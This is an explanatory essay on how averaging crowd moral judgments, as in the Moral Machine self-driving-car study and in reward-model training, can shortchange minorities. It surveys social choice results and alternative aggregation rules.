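# "Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?": what minorities lose when an AI averages people's moral judgments

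## How would a machine act on a crowd's moral judgments?

The Moral Machine is a website on which visitors decide what a self-driving car should do when an unavoidable crash will kill somebody whichever way the car goes. A team based at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) put it online in June 2016 to study how people judge such dilemmas, and it collected tens of millions of answers. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and MIT then used the answers to build a program that makes the choice itself. They fitted a model to each visitor's judgments and averaged the models. They hoped that by computing what the public as a whole would prefer, a machine could act on moral questions that ethicists have not settled.

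Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023) showed in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* that averaging everyone's views can be a poor compromise, because a minority gets its way less often than its share of the population would suggest. Historians usually credit the phrase "tyranny of the majority" to Alexis de Tocqueville, the French political writer, who used it in *Democracy in America* (1835) for the power of a democratic majority to override everyone else. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill reported that political thinkers by then generally counted it among "the evils against which society requires to be on its guard".

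Social choice theory is the study of rules that turn many people's preferences into one decision. Elections are the standard example, and averaging a million models of people's moral views is another.

### What the Moral Machine asked and found

In each dilemma, the car can stay on course or swerve. Staying on course kills one group of one to five characters and spares another, and swerving does the reverse. In one example, staying on course kills two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against the signal, while swerving kills the car's passengers, a man, a woman and a boy. The visitor only has to click on the outcome they prefer. The characters come from a cast of 20 that includes a baby in a stroller, a pregnant woman, doctors, athletes, executives, a homeless person, a criminal, a dog and a cat.

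The site presents dilemmas in sessions of 13. One is entirely random, and the other 12 include two on each of six contrasts: gender, age, fitness, social status, species and the number of victims. The site also randomises whether the car must swerve to spare a given group, whether the victims are passengers or pedestrians, and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally. These nine factors allow roughly 26 million dilemmas, so any one visitor sees only a tiny fraction of them.

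Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018), in *The Moral Machine experiment*, analysed 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries, dependencies and territories. The three strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. On age, the probability of sparing young characters was 0.49 higher than that of sparing elderly ones, with everything else averaged out. Respondents also favoured women over men, athletes over overweight people and executives over the homeless, but more weakly. Nearly half a million visitors filled in a survey about themselves, and splitting them by age, education, gender, income, politics or religion never reversed the direction of a preference. Men, for instance, also preferred to spare women, only less strongly than women did. (These are averages within groups, and they leave room for plenty of individuals who think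 the opposite.)

Countries differed more. Awad and colleagues found that the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents fell into three clusters, which they labelled Western, Eastern and Southern. The Eastern cluster, which includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, had a much weaker preference for sparing the young. The Southern cluster, mostly Latin America and countries with French influence, had a stronger one, but a weaker preference than the other two clusters for sparing humans over pets. Respondents in poorer countries with weaker legal institutions were more tolerant of jaywalkers. Respondents in countries with more economic inequality treated high-status and low-status characters more unequally.

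The respondents chose to take part, which is one reason Awad and colleagues warn policymakers not to treat the data as decisive. Self-selection also affects how much each country counts in an average. The number of respondents per country in the cluster analysis ranged from 101 to 448,125, so a simple mean over all respondents would mostly reflect the views of the countries with the most respondents.

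### From answers to a decision

The program uses a plain mean over visitors. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) set out the method in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*. The 2018 conference version was the first publication to use the Moral Machine data. They meant the method as a last resort, for cases where every technical way of avoiding the dilemma has failed and the law does not settle the matter. The method has four steps.

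The first step is to collect comparisons. The team had 18,254,285 of them from 1,303,778 voters, or about 14 each. They described each outcome with 23 numbers: whether the victims are passengers or pedestrians, whether they are crossing legally, how many there are of each of the 20 characters, and how many in total.

The second step is to learn a model of each voter. The model is a preference vector, a list of weights saying how much that person cares about each feature. An outcome's score for the person is the weighted sum of its features:

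score = β · x = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + β₂₃x₂₃

where x is the outcome's list of features and β the person's preference vector. People are not perfectly consistent, so the model adds a random wobble to each score, of the same size for everyone. The probability that a person picks outcome x over outcome z is then Φ(β · (x − z)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the two scores are equal the model predicts a coin toss, and if x is ahead by one point it predicts that the person picks x about 84% of the time. The program looks for the weights that make the voter's actual answers most probable.

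The third step is to summarize the models. Evaluating all 1.3 million would take too long when a car is about to crash, so the program combines them beforehand by taking the mean of their vectors. This rule is called the averaging mechanism, and its result is the aggregate vector. The rule is appealing because scores are linear in the weights, so the aggregate vector's score for any outcome is exactly the average of the individual vectors' scores.

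In the last step, the car scores each available option with the aggregate vector and takes the highest. Formally, this is a vote. Noothigattu and colleagues prove that a large class of voting rules, including all the common ones, would accept the highest-scoring option as a winner, so there is no need to choose among those rules. But the summary model generates the voters in that theorem, and they amount to a single average person plus random variation. The averaging has already settled how to weigh one real person against another before the voting rule is applied.

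### A worked example

Suppose there are only two features, the total number of people spared and the number of children spared. The car can save two adults, which is the outcome (2, 0), or one child, which is (1, 1). Ana cares only about the total, and her preference vector is (1, 0). Ben gives some weight to the total and more to children, and his is (0.6, 0.8).

| | Vector | Score for two adults | Score for one child | Preferred outcome |
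| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ana | (1, 0) | 2 | 1 | two adults |
| Ben | (0.6, 0.8) | 1.2 | 1.4 | one child |
| Mean | (0.8, 0.4) | 1.6 | 1.2 | two adults |

The car saves the two adults. Ana and Ben disagree, and Ana's preference prevails because the gap between her two scores is 1 and the gap between Ben's is only 0.2. If a second person with Ben's vector joins them, the car still saves the adults, by about 1.47 to 1.27, although two of the three people would rather it saved the child. The averaging mechanism adds up strengths of preference, as the model measures them, rather than counting how many people prefer each option, so it can favour a minority in a single case. The result of Feffer and colleagues concerns all the cases on which two groups disagree, taken together.

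The car's choice can depend on how the model measures the strength of each person's preferences. Multiplying Ben's vector by ten gives (6, 8), which ranks every pair of outcomes as before. But averaging it with Ana's vector gives (3.5, 4), which scores the adults at 7 and the child at 7.5. The car now saves the child, even though neither Ana nor Ben has changed their mind.

Noothigattu and colleagues average the fitted vectors and describe no step that first scales them to equal length. Their model assumes the same amount of random variation in everyone's answers, so a longer vector means that a person's answers follow the features more predictably. That person moves the average more than someone whose answers are erratic. It is hard to see why predictability should give anyone more influence over who lives.

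With about 14 answers and 23 weights per voter, some vector of weights will often reproduce all of a voter's answers. Making that vector longer then keeps improving the fit, so its final length may depend on little more than when the software stops. Feffer and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that every vector has length 1, which makes their version cleaner, and arguably fairer, than the original.

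### How accurate was it?

On 3,000 test dilemmas built from the Moral Machine data, the program chose the "right" option 98.2% of the time when there were two options and 95.1% when there were ten. The right option here is the winner of a vote among the modelled voters, which the team estimated by drawing voters at random and sampling a ranking from each one's model. The figures therefore measure how often the program's shortcut gives the same answer as polling the individual models. They do not measure agreement with people's actual choices, which Noothigattu and colleagues say they could not check because nobody knows what the real 1.3 million voters would jointly choose. They also do not show how a minority fares, because the program is scored against the crowd's choice.

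The models of individual voters are probably the weaker part of the method. Noothigattu and colleagues ran a simulation with 20 artificial voters whose true preferences they knew. Models learned from 30 comparisons per voter led to the correct winner 84.3% of the time, and models learned from 100 did so 92.4% of the time. Moral Machine voters supplied only 14 comparisons each. The team accepts that this may be too few for truly accurate models, but expects averaging to cancel out much of the noise. That is a reasonable expectation for random mistakes, but averaging would not remove mistakes that many voters share.

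### Averaging since then

The program was a proof of concept, and no carmaker appears in any of this work. But Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) have since used the method in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* to decide what a policy for allocating donor hearts in the United States should aim at. Their 26 respondents, recruited from academic communities, compared the overall results of two hypothetical policies rather than choosing which of two patients should get a heart. The comparisons covered six measures, such as the years of life gained per donor, survival on the waiting list and the transplant rate for disadvantaged patients. The team derived a preference vector for each person from about 40 comparisons, scaled each vector to length 1 and took the mean.

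They justify using the mean by the same linearity that the worked example relies on. If a person's score for a policy stands for that person's welfare, then the policy with the highest score under the mean vector maximises average welfare. This is a stronger argument than convenience, but it depends on the scaling. Welfare can only be averaged across people in a common unit, and here that unit comes from the decision to give every vector the same length. Zilberstein and colleagues acknowledge that aggregation requires a common normalisation, and they call the mean one of many possible strategies.

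The averages also hide some disagreement. With each person's weights rescaled to sum to 1, the average weight was 0.37 for years of life gained, 0.28 for waiting-list survival, and 0.10 for the transplant rate among patients who are biologically hard to match. The last of these had a standard deviation of 0.16. Weights cannot fall below zero, so a spread that wide means a few respondents cared a great deal about those patients while most cared little. In simulations on US transplant records from April to December 2019, a policy optimised for the average weights achieved 95% of the best score possible with hindsight, against 66% for the existing rules. Both percentages are based on the average weights, so they cannot show how well the policy would satisfy those few respondents.

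Developers also use pairwise comparisons to train language models. People compare AI answers, and a model called a reward model learns from their comparisons to score new answers. Developers then use the scores to train the language model to give answers that score well.

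## How much say does a minority keep when preferences are averaged?

In a population where 75% of people hold one view and 25% hold another, averaging honestly reported preferences gives the minority its way in less than 25% of the cases on which the two groups disagree, and that share shrinks towards zero as the groups' views move apart. If both groups report strategically, the minority wins none of those cases in any stable outcome. Feffer and colleagues derived these results from a deliberately simple model. Their paper is theoretical and takes no measurements from Moral Machine data, so it doesn't show how any actual minority fared.

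### The model

The population has a majority and a minority, and the minority's share, α, is below 0.5. Everyone in a group has the same preference vector, which has length 1. The aggregate vector is (1 − α) times the majority's vector plus α times the minority's. Only its direction matters, because changing its length does not change which outcome scores higher.

Any two vectors lie in a common plane, however many features they have, so we can picture the two groups' preferences as arrows from the centre of a circle. The angle between them, φ, measures how far apart the groups are, from 0° (they agree on everything) to 180° (they agree on nothing).

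A disputed case is a choice between two outcomes that the majority and the minority rank in opposite order. Subtracting the second outcome's list of features from the first's gives another arrow. A group prefers the first outcome if this arrow falls in the half of the circle centred on the group's own vector, and otherwise it prefers the second. If two groups' vectors are φ apart, their half-circles fail to overlap in two wedges, each φ wide, and the groups disagree when the arrow falls in either wedge. Feffer and colleagues assume that outcomes are spread evenly in all directions, so the groups disagree on 2φ/360° of all cases, which is φ/180°, or φ/π in radians. That is one case in six at 30° and half of them at 90°.

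### If everyone is honest

The aggregate vector lies between the two groups' vectors, at an angle θ from the majority's. By the same reasoning as before, the aggregate's judgment differs from the majority's on θ/180° of all cases, and it matches the minority's in every one of them. The minority therefore wins θ/φ of the disputed cases.

To find θ, split the aggregate into a part that points along the majority's vector and a part at right angles to it. The majority contributes 1 − α along its own direction. The minority contributes α cos φ in that direction and α sin φ across it. So

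tan θ = α sin φ / (1 − α + α cos φ)

For a 25% minority at 90°, tan θ is 0.25/0.75, which makes θ 18.4°. The minority wins 18.4/90, or 20.5%, of the disputed cases. A proportional rule, under which a group gets its way in at least about its population share of disputed cases, would need θ to be about 22.5°. The formula gives these shares for other groups:

| Minority's share of the population | Wins at 30° | Wins at 90° | Wins at 150° |
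| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 9.7% | 7.0% | 2.3% |
| 25% | 24.6% | 20.5% | 8.8% |
| 40% | 39.8% | 37.4% | 25.5% |

All of these are sub-proportional, meaning that the minority wins a smaller share of disputed cases than its share of the population. Feffer and colleagues plot this pattern without proving it, but the geometry shows that it always holds. The mean of two vectors lies on the straight line between their tips, a quarter of the way along from the majority's tip if the minority is 25%. The ends of that line are further from the centre of the circle than its middle is, so the quarter nearest the majority spans less than a quarter of the angle. When the groups nearly agree, the line is short and the loss is tiny. When they are nearly opposed, the line passes close to the centre, and the aggregate hardly turns until the groups are close to equal in size. At 180°, the minority's vector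 only shortens the majority's, so the minority wins none of the disputed cases.

For a 25% minority, θ peaks at 19.5°, when the groups are about 109° apart. As the groups move further apart than that, the minority wins fewer cases in total, even though the groups disagree on more of them.

If people report their preferences honestly, averaging them is at least a partial compromise, and it is better for the minority than a majority vote on each case. Chandak, Goel and Peters (2023) point out in *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* that under such votes a fixed bloc of 51% would win every decision.

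The verdict also depends on which cases are counted. *The End Justifies the Mean* (Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) mainly uses a more lenient standard, under which a 25% minority should agree with the program on at least 25% of all cases, disputed or not. Averaging easily meets this standard when the groups are 90° apart, since the minority then agrees with the program 60% of the time, and it fails only when they are much further apart. But most of that agreement comes from cases where the majority wanted the same thing, which Baharav and colleagues themselves call a free "win", so disputed cases are a better test of whether a minority has any influence of its own.

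### If groups report strategically

Now suppose that each group can report any vector of length 1, true or not, and wants to get its way as often as possible. The majority can then always make the aggregate point in its own true direction. The minority's report adds an arrow of length α to the sum, and the majority's adds a longer one, of length 1 − α. If the minority's arrow points partly to one side, the majority can tilt its own report to the other side to cancel that sideways part, and because its arrow is longer, the sum will still point the way the majority wants.

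In the 90° example, the minority reports truthfully, which adds a component of 0.25 at right angles to the majority's true vector. The majority cancels this component by rotating its own report, which has length 0.75, away from the minority's by 19.5°, the angle whose sine is 0.25/0.75. The aggregate then points along the majority's true vector, and the minority's share of disputed cases falls from 20.5% to zero, although it has not changed its report.

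In a pure-strategy equilibrium, each group submits a definite report, and neither group could get a better result by changing only its own. If the aggregate differs from the majority's true vector, the majority can get a better result by changing its report, so the pair of reports is not an equilibrium. The majority therefore wins every dispute at any pure-strategy equilibrium.

Such an equilibrium does not always exist, because it also requires that the minority cannot do better by changing its report. The minority can turn the aggregate at most arcsin(α/(1 − α)) away from the majority's report, or 19.5° for a 25% minority, by reporting a vector at right angles to the resulting aggregate. At equilibrium the majority has moved its report 19.5° away from the minority's side, so even when the minority turns the aggregate back as far as it can, the aggregate only reaches the majority's true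 view.

This breaks down when the groups are almost opposed. With a 25% minority, the minority's true vector is φ + 19.5° from the majority's report. If that angle exceeds 180°, the shorter way around the circle is in the other direction, so the minority does better by pulling the average that way. The majority then wants to change its report, the minority wants to change its own in response, and the reports never settle. Feffer and colleagues show that an equilibrium exists only if φ is below 180° − arcsin(α/(1 − α)), which is about 160.5° for a 25% minority and 138.2° for a 40% one. They do not determine how a minority would fare above those limits.

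The minority can also exploit the rule if the majority is honest. With honest reports, a 25% minority 30° from the majority would win 24.6% of disputes. If it exaggerates its report enough to turn the aggregate by the maximum 19.5°, it wins about 65%. The majority still has an advantage because it can fully counter this tactic, while the minority cannot fully counter the majority.

### Do the members of a group need to coordinate?

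The model treats each group as a single player, but a real majority might be a million people answering separately. Feffer and colleagues argue informally that this makes no difference, as long as people know the direction of the aggregate vector and the relative sizes of the groups. If uncoordinated reports led to a different aggregate from coordinated ones, at least one group would be doing worse than it could. Since everyone in a group wants the same thing, at least one member of that group would be failing to maximise their own satisfaction, which a rational person would not do.

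The last step does not follow, because a group can do worse than it could even when none of its members is making a mistake. Each member can change only their own report. Similarly, two friends who always meet at the worse of two cafés would do better if they both switched, but neither would gain by going to the better café alone.

I think the conclusion about equilibrium can be rescued, though, with a different argument.

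If a person cannot bring the aggregate all the way to their own view, their best report is a vector at right angles to the aggregate, on the side of their own view. If the aggregate differed from the majority's view, every member of the majority would report that vector. Together they would push the aggregate toward their view with weight 1 − α, and the minority could push back with at most α, so the aggregate would move. Any stable pattern of individual reports therefore also makes the aggregate match the majority's view.

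That pattern is harder to reach without coordination. If everyone in the 90° example starts by reporting honestly, and each member of the majority then separately chooses their best reply, they all report a vector at right angles to the aggregate. Together, these reports move the aggregate from 18° on the minority's side of the majority's own view to 63° on the other side. The program would then decide about 35% of all cases against the wishes of both groups. To avoid overshooting, people would have to know how far everyone else was shifting, or adjust gradually over many rounds.

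### How much depends on the assumptions?

Feffer and colleagues say that they assume uniform groups only to make the analysis clear, and that the problems "do not simply disappear" when people within a group differ, as they do in real groups. That seems right, but how often the minority wins can change a lot. Suppose the 75% majority consists of two equal factions whose vectors are at right angles to each other and to the minority's. The minority then wins about 42% of its disputes with either faction, because the other faction is often on its side. It wins only about 12% of the disputes in which both factions oppose it.

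The assumption that outcomes are spread evenly matters most for the honest case. At 90°, the aggregate sides with a 25% minority in an 18.4° slice of each 90° wedge of disputes. The minority wins most disputes if the dilemmas a car meets mostly fall in that slice, and hardly any if they mostly fall outside it. Moral Machine outcomes are counts of characters, and there is no reason to expect them to be evenly spread. Baharav and colleagues defend the assumption as natural for features expressed as percentiles of independent traits, but such features fill a square or a cube, which is not the same in every direction.

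The harshest results hold without this assumption. Baharav and colleagues prove that a minority directly opposed to the majority gets nothing from honest averaging, whatever the mix of cases. The majority's ability to cancel the minority's pull does not depend on the mix either.

The model assumes that everyone's vector has the same length. In a summary for general readers, Feffer and colleagues explain that this prevents any one individual from having undue influence. Noothigattu and colleagues did not impose equal lengths, so their original program could treat a minority better or worse than the model predicts, depending on whose answers were more consistent. For example, if the minority's vectors were three times as long as the majority's, a 25% minority would have as much influence on the average as the majority and would win half of the disputes. If people could report vectors of any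 length, the minority could cancel the majority's influence just as the majority can cancel the minority's, so the majority would lose its advantage.

In the model, people also report their vectors directly, as if they had answered an unlimited number of comparisons. This is a reasonable simplification, because if averaging causes trouble even with perfect knowledge of everyone's preferences, better surveys will not fix it. Strategic reporting is less realistic when each visitor gives only 14 answers. A shift of 19.5° changes a visitor's choice in about 11% of evenly spread cases, so the visitor would have to falsify one or two answers and could not aim the shift with any precision.

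Visitors to the Moral Machine also had little reason to answer strategically, since they were taking part in a study and could not see the aggregate vector. The strategic results are more relevant to a system whose users know that their answers will influence it, can see its current aggregate vector, and know roughly how many people agree with them.

### How far apart are people in practice?

An honest minority's loss depends heavily on the angle between its vector and the majority's. Baharav and colleagues fitted one vector to each of 137 countries in the Moral Machine data and found that two countries were 21° apart on average and 54° at most. At 21°, a 25% minority wins 24.8% of disputes under the two-group formula, which is almost exactly proportional. But each country's vector pools the answers of everyone in it, so these angles don't reflect disagreements within a country.

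The angles also depend on which features the model includes. When Baharav and colleagues kept only the two that divided countries most, the weights on large women and male executives, the average angle rose to 80°. Each country was entitled to agreement on 1/137 of all comparisons, and under averaging the worst-served country got 0.4 times that share.

Individuals differ more than countries do. In a study of who should receive a kidney, the vectors of 404 respondents were 57° apart on average and 147° at most. Baharav and colleagues treat each respondent as a group of one, entitled to agreement on 1/404 of comparisons. Averaging gave even the worst-served person 134 times that share. This is still only about a third of the simulated comparisons, while choosing at random would be expected to match that person's preferences about half the time.

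## Would another way of combining preferences protect minorities?

Several rules give a minority more influence than averaging does, though each has a new drawback. The median, the most familiar alternative to the mean, gives it less. The coordinate-wise median uses the middle of the weights people report for each feature. Feffer and colleagues point out that if 75% of people share a single vector, the middle weight is theirs on every feature, so the majority wins every dispute even if everyone is honest. The geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to everyone's vector, has the same result, because moving it away from a uniform majority adds more distance for the 75% than it can save for the 25%.

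The coordinate-wise median is attractive because it resists lying by individuals, provided each person wants every weight to be as close as possible to their own. If my weight on children is above the median, I can't raise the median by reporting an even higher weight, and reporting one below the median could only move it further from my view. But a car's choices depend only on the direction of the vector of weights, and a lie can bring the median's direction closer to the liar's own. Suppose three people's vectors are (0.6, 0.8), (0.96, 0.28) and (0.28, −0.96). The median is (0.6, 0.28), which is 28° from the first person's view. If that person reports (0.28, 0.96), the median becomes (0.28, 0.28), which is only 8° away.

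The median can also fail to produce a decision. Suppose people fall into three groups of 37.5%, 37.5% and 25%, and each group cares about a single, different feature. More than half of the people then give each feature zero weight, so all three medians are zero and the car scores every outcome equally.

### Drawing a person at random

Under random dictatorship, the program draws one person at random and follows that person's preferences. A 25% minority then wins 25% of disputed cases on average, however far apart the groups are. The rule is also strategy-proof, because a person's report only matters if the program draws them, and then they do best by reporting truthfully. With a 25% minority at 90° from the majority, the average person agrees with the car in 81% of all cases, slightly less than the 82% under averaging with honest reports.

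Feffer and colleagues accept that this rule solves the problems they found with averaging, but they cite objections to it. Allan Gibbard, the philosopher who proved some of the main theorems about strategic voting, thought that such rules leave "too much to chance". The economist Richard Zeckhauser doubted that one person's preferences should settle "momentous social decisions".

Some of this worry depends on how often the program draws. If it draws one person for all cars and all time, the minority has a 25% chance of winning every dispute and otherwise wins none. If it draws again for each dilemma, the minority will almost certainly win between 210 and 290 of the first 1,000 disputes. But frequent draws don't screen out anyone's views. If one person in a thousand would always sacrifice the homeless to save executives, the car will do so in about one relevant dilemma in a thousand.

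### Averaging an amount

Averaging itself can protect a minority when the decision is about an amount. Renault and Trannoy (2003), in *Protecting Minorities through the Average Voting Rule*, studied votes on a single number between 0 and 1, such as the share of school funding that goes to a minority's schools. Each voter names a number, and the outcome is the weighted mean. If 25% of voters want those schools to get all the money and 75% want them to get none, a majority vote gives the schools nothing, while the average gives them a quarter. Neither group can get a result it likes better by lying, because each is already naming the most extreme number it can. Renault and Trannoy compare the rule to the tax systems of Ontario and Saskatchewan, where households can choose which school board receives their property taxes.

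People do exaggerate in this model, and at equilibrium nearly everyone votes for one of the extremes. Suppose the majority wants the minority's schools to get 10%. It votes for 0%, the minority votes for 100%, and the outcome is 25%, which is the minority's share of the votes. If the majority wants them to get 30%, though, it can exaggerate downwards just enough to make the outcome exactly 30%, the same as in a majority vote. The minority gains from averaging only if its share of the votes is larger than the amount the majority would choose.

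This explains the contrast with the equilibrium result for preference vectors. On a scale from 0 to 1, a majority near one end can't exaggerate much further, but a circle of directions has no ends, so the majority can always exaggerate enough to cancel the minority's influence. Money can also be divided, whereas a car has to hit one group or the other, so people who disagree about which can compromise only if different groups prevail in different cases.

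### Taking turns over many decisions

Chandak and colleagues do this by tracking past results instead of relying on chance. They keep the separate models and have them vote on each decision, under rules that make a group more likely to win if it has often lost before.

One of these rules is the Method of Equal Shares. Suppose four voters face eight decisions, and three of them always disagree with the fourth. Each voter starts with a budget of 1, and each decision costs 0.5, so that the total budget of 4 exactly covers all eight. Only the supporters of the winning option pay for it, and the rule picks the option that costs each of its supporters least. The three would pay 1/6 each, while the fourth would have to pay 0.5 alone, so the three win the first six decisions, which use up their budgets. The fourth voter then buys the last two. The result is 6 to 2, which matches the 3 to 1 split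 among the voters, whereas majority voting would give 8 to 0.

The minority has to wait until the end for its wins, and the rule works only if the number of decisions is known in advance, which is awkward for cars. A group that disagrees with the majority only in the early rounds can also get nothing. In one of Chandak and colleagues' examples, with three voters and six decisions, one voter cares only about the first three decisions and loses all of them. Another rule, Sequential Phragmén, avoids these problems by giving priority to voters who have won less so far. With the same four voters, the lone dissenter wins about every fourth decision, and the number of decisions doesn't have to be known in advance.

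Using either rule in cars would require a shared record of past decisions. It would also mean treating identical dilemmas differently, so whether a pedestrian lives could depend on whether the crash was the third or fourth in the sequence. Random dictatorship also treats identical dilemmas differently. Both rules count every decision equally, so a minority might win its share of disputes but lose the ones it cares about most. Chandak and colleagues suggest extending the rules to weight decisions by importance.

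They tested the idea on Moral Machine data. Because each visitor gave so few answers, they trained one model for each of 197 countries and treated the countries as voters. In each of 100 rounds, each country voted for whichever of 100 options its model scored highest. For comparison, they trained a single model on 100 answers from every country and had it make the decisions by itself. In 84% of rounds, this pooled model chose the same option as simple approval voting, which picks the option with the most votes. The five proportional rules they tested spread satisfaction more equally across countries, and the country at the 25th percentile of satisfaction did better under them.

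So a model trained on everyone's answers does not automatically produce a compromise, even when every country contributes the same amount of data. The test is weaker evidence about how minorities within a country would fare. Chandak and colleagues also generated options specifically to divide the countries, because the models mostly agreed on randomly drawn ones. Nor is this a direct test of what Feffer and colleagues proved, because the pooled model is not an average of separate vectors.

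Strategic voting remains a problem. Under the Method of Equal Shares, a voter who expects a popular option to win anyway can pretend not to support it, let its other supporters pay for it, and save their own budget for a closer decision. Chandak and colleagues note that an earlier impossibility theorem rules out any strategy-proof proportional rule in their setting. The theorem doesn't apply to random dictatorship because that rule is proportional only on average.

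### Blocking the worst options

A minority might care more about preventing outcomes it finds intolerable than about winning its share of decisions. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026) proposes rules for deciding which options are acceptable, before anyone chooses among them. Each voter ranks the options and says which ones they approve of.

The basic idea is to give each group a veto in proportion to its size. A group with 25% of the voters can block an option if all its members disapprove of it and all of them prefer more than 75% of the options to it. The group can therefore rule out roughly the quarter of the options it considers worst, regardless of what everyone else prefers. The members have to agree with each other, so an option can survive even if many people dislike it for unrelated reasons.

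Dong and colleagues address this serious weakness by comparing the size of the blocking group with the number of people who approve the option. If 25 people object to an option and 75 approve it, the ratio is one third, and the objectors can block it if they all rank it in the bottom third. If the objectors outnumber the approvers, the ratio is above 1 and they can block the option wherever they rank it. An option therefore needs the approval of at least half the voters to pass, and small groups have only slightly more power than under the basic veto.

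The Moral Machine test used 137 voters with learned moral weights (probably countries, since Baharav and colleagues fitted the same number) and 60 sets of 100 possible policies. The basic veto accepted at least one policy with less than 50% approval in all 60 sets. None of the seven rules tested, including a simple requirement of majority approval, accepted a policy that a minority could have blocked under the basic veto, so a veto added no protection on this data. Every set also contained at least one policy that all 137 voters approved.

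Giving minorities the power to block outcomes made more difference in two other datasets. In 37 of 60 tests built from 301 people's views on allocating kidneys, the majority requirement accepted a policy that a minority could have blocked. In 50 of 319 cases where people ranked four AI answers to an ethical prompt, it accepted an answer that a minority could have blocked. This fits the earlier evidence that individuals disagree more than countries do.

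Dong and colleagues assume that voters are truthful. But people can't help block an option they approve of, so a group might gain by claiming to disapprove of options it finds merely mediocre. A veto also protects a minority from only the options it ranks lowest. If the majority's preferences decide among the rest, the minority could still lose every remaining dispute.

### How reward models combine preferences

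*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) observes that developers who train a reward model on pooled comparisons from many people are also using a voting rule, often without meaning to. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved that this rule is Borda count, which ranks each answer by the average share of people who prefer it to each of the others.

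The standard fitting procedure adjusts the scores until each answer's predicted number of wins matches its actual number. A higher score always means more predicted wins, so the answers end up ranked by their average share of wins. The proof assumes unlimited data, comparisons between pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a model flexible enough to give any answer any score. The result can change under other conditions. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) cites a proof that if only one person labels each comparison, the ranking follows the majority on each pair instead.

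With two answers, Borda count is just majority rule. If 51% of people prefer one answer, its score is higher by only about 0.04, but a language model trained purely to maximise the score will give that answer every time. (In practice, developers usually penalise the language model for moving too far from its starting behaviour, which softens the effect.)

With three answers, Borda count can overrule a majority. Suppose 51% of people rank the answers A, B, C and 49% rank them B, C, A:

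| Answer | Share preferring it to A | To B | To C | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | – | 51% | 51% | 51% |
| B | 49% | – | 100% | 74.5% |
| C | 49% | 0% | – | 24.5% |

B wins, although most people prefer A. This seems a reasonable compromise, because B is everyone's first or second choice and A is the last choice of nearly half the people.

But the protection depends on which other answers are in the data. Without C, A wins. If the minority is only 25%, A beats B by 75% to 62.5%, but adding two more answers that everyone ranks where they ranked C raises B's average to 81%, and B wins. The majority can also undo the compromise by lying. If the 51% claim to rank the answers A, C, B, the averages become 51% for A, 50% for C and 49% for B, so A wins. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that annotators have this kind of incentive to misreport.

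Borda count also doesn't measure how much an answer matters to each person. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to college and learns from its customers, most of whom come from high-income families. The high-income customers would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. Most users benefit slightly, but some students miss information they need to afford college.

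### Training for proportional answers

Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, try to make a language model give each answer in proportion to the number of people who favour it. If 51% of people like one answer best and 49% another, the model should give the first about 51% of the time. This is random dictatorship again, but pooled comparisons don't reveal exactly how many people like each answer best, because different populations can produce the same comparisons.

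The comparisons do set an upper limit on how many people can like an answer best. If B gets 49% of the votes against A, at most 49% of people can like B best, since anyone who did would have voted for it. Kim and colleagues set each answer's limit at its lowest vote share against any rival, and make its probability of being chosen proportional to that limit. In the three-answer example, the limits are 51% for A, 49% for B and 0% for C, so the probabilities match the two groups' shares.

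The match is looser when there is a popular compromise. Suppose 40% rank the answers A, C, B, another 40% rank them B, C, A, and 20% like C best and split evenly between A and B. The limits are 40%, 40% and 60%. These sum to 140%, so the model divides each limit by 1.4, giving A and B 29% of the time each and C 43%. The method guarantees every group at least its population share divided by the sum of the limits, which is 71% of its share in this example. Developers can calculate this figure from their data. No method that uses only pairwise comparisons can give a strong guarantee for all populations. With ten possible answers, for example, none can always guarantee every group more than a fifth of its share.

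A group can still gain by lying about its preferences, but Kim and colleagues prove that one with 25% of the population can never push the probability of its favourite answer above 62.5%. This bound is loose, but standard training has no such bound below 100%.

They tested the method on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films and on a small language model with simulated preferences about colours and the expertise and style of answers. For films, the standard method was RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual way of training with a reward model). For the other tasks, it was a variant that trains directly on the comparisons. The table shows how much of its proportional share the worst-served group received, and how often evaluators would prefer the result to a baseline, which was either a random film or the language model's answer before this training.

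| Task | Worst-served group, proportional method | Worst-served group, standard method | Win rate, proportional method | Win rate, standard method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Films | 49% | 0% | 60% | 78% |
| Colours | 9% | 0% | 62% | 86% |
| Expertise | 14% | 13% | 76% | 77% |
| Style | 50% | 38% | 84% | 85% |

Proportionality greatly reduces general popularity in the film and colour tasks but only slightly in the expertise and style tasks, though the gain for expertise is also tiny. The expertise and style tasks most resemble real language-model training, but GPT-4.1 both supplied the comparisons and sorted the model's answers into groups, which Kim and colleagues say adds noise. Even a perfect version would give each user one group's favourite answer, picked by chance, when an answer that explained the disagreement might serve them better.

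## Should a crowd's moral preferences decide what an AI does?

A perfectly fair way of combining preferences would not settle whether they should decide who lives. The case for letting them decide starts from the fact that a car heading for an unavoidable crash has to do something, and moral philosophers have argued for centuries without agreeing on what. Noothigattu and colleagues conclude that designers need a substitute for the correct principles, and they propose an "approximation as agreed upon by society", an idea borrowed from earlier work on fairness. Otherwise, a few engineers would decide by themselves. Under their proposal, the crowd would decide only what engineering and the law leave open.

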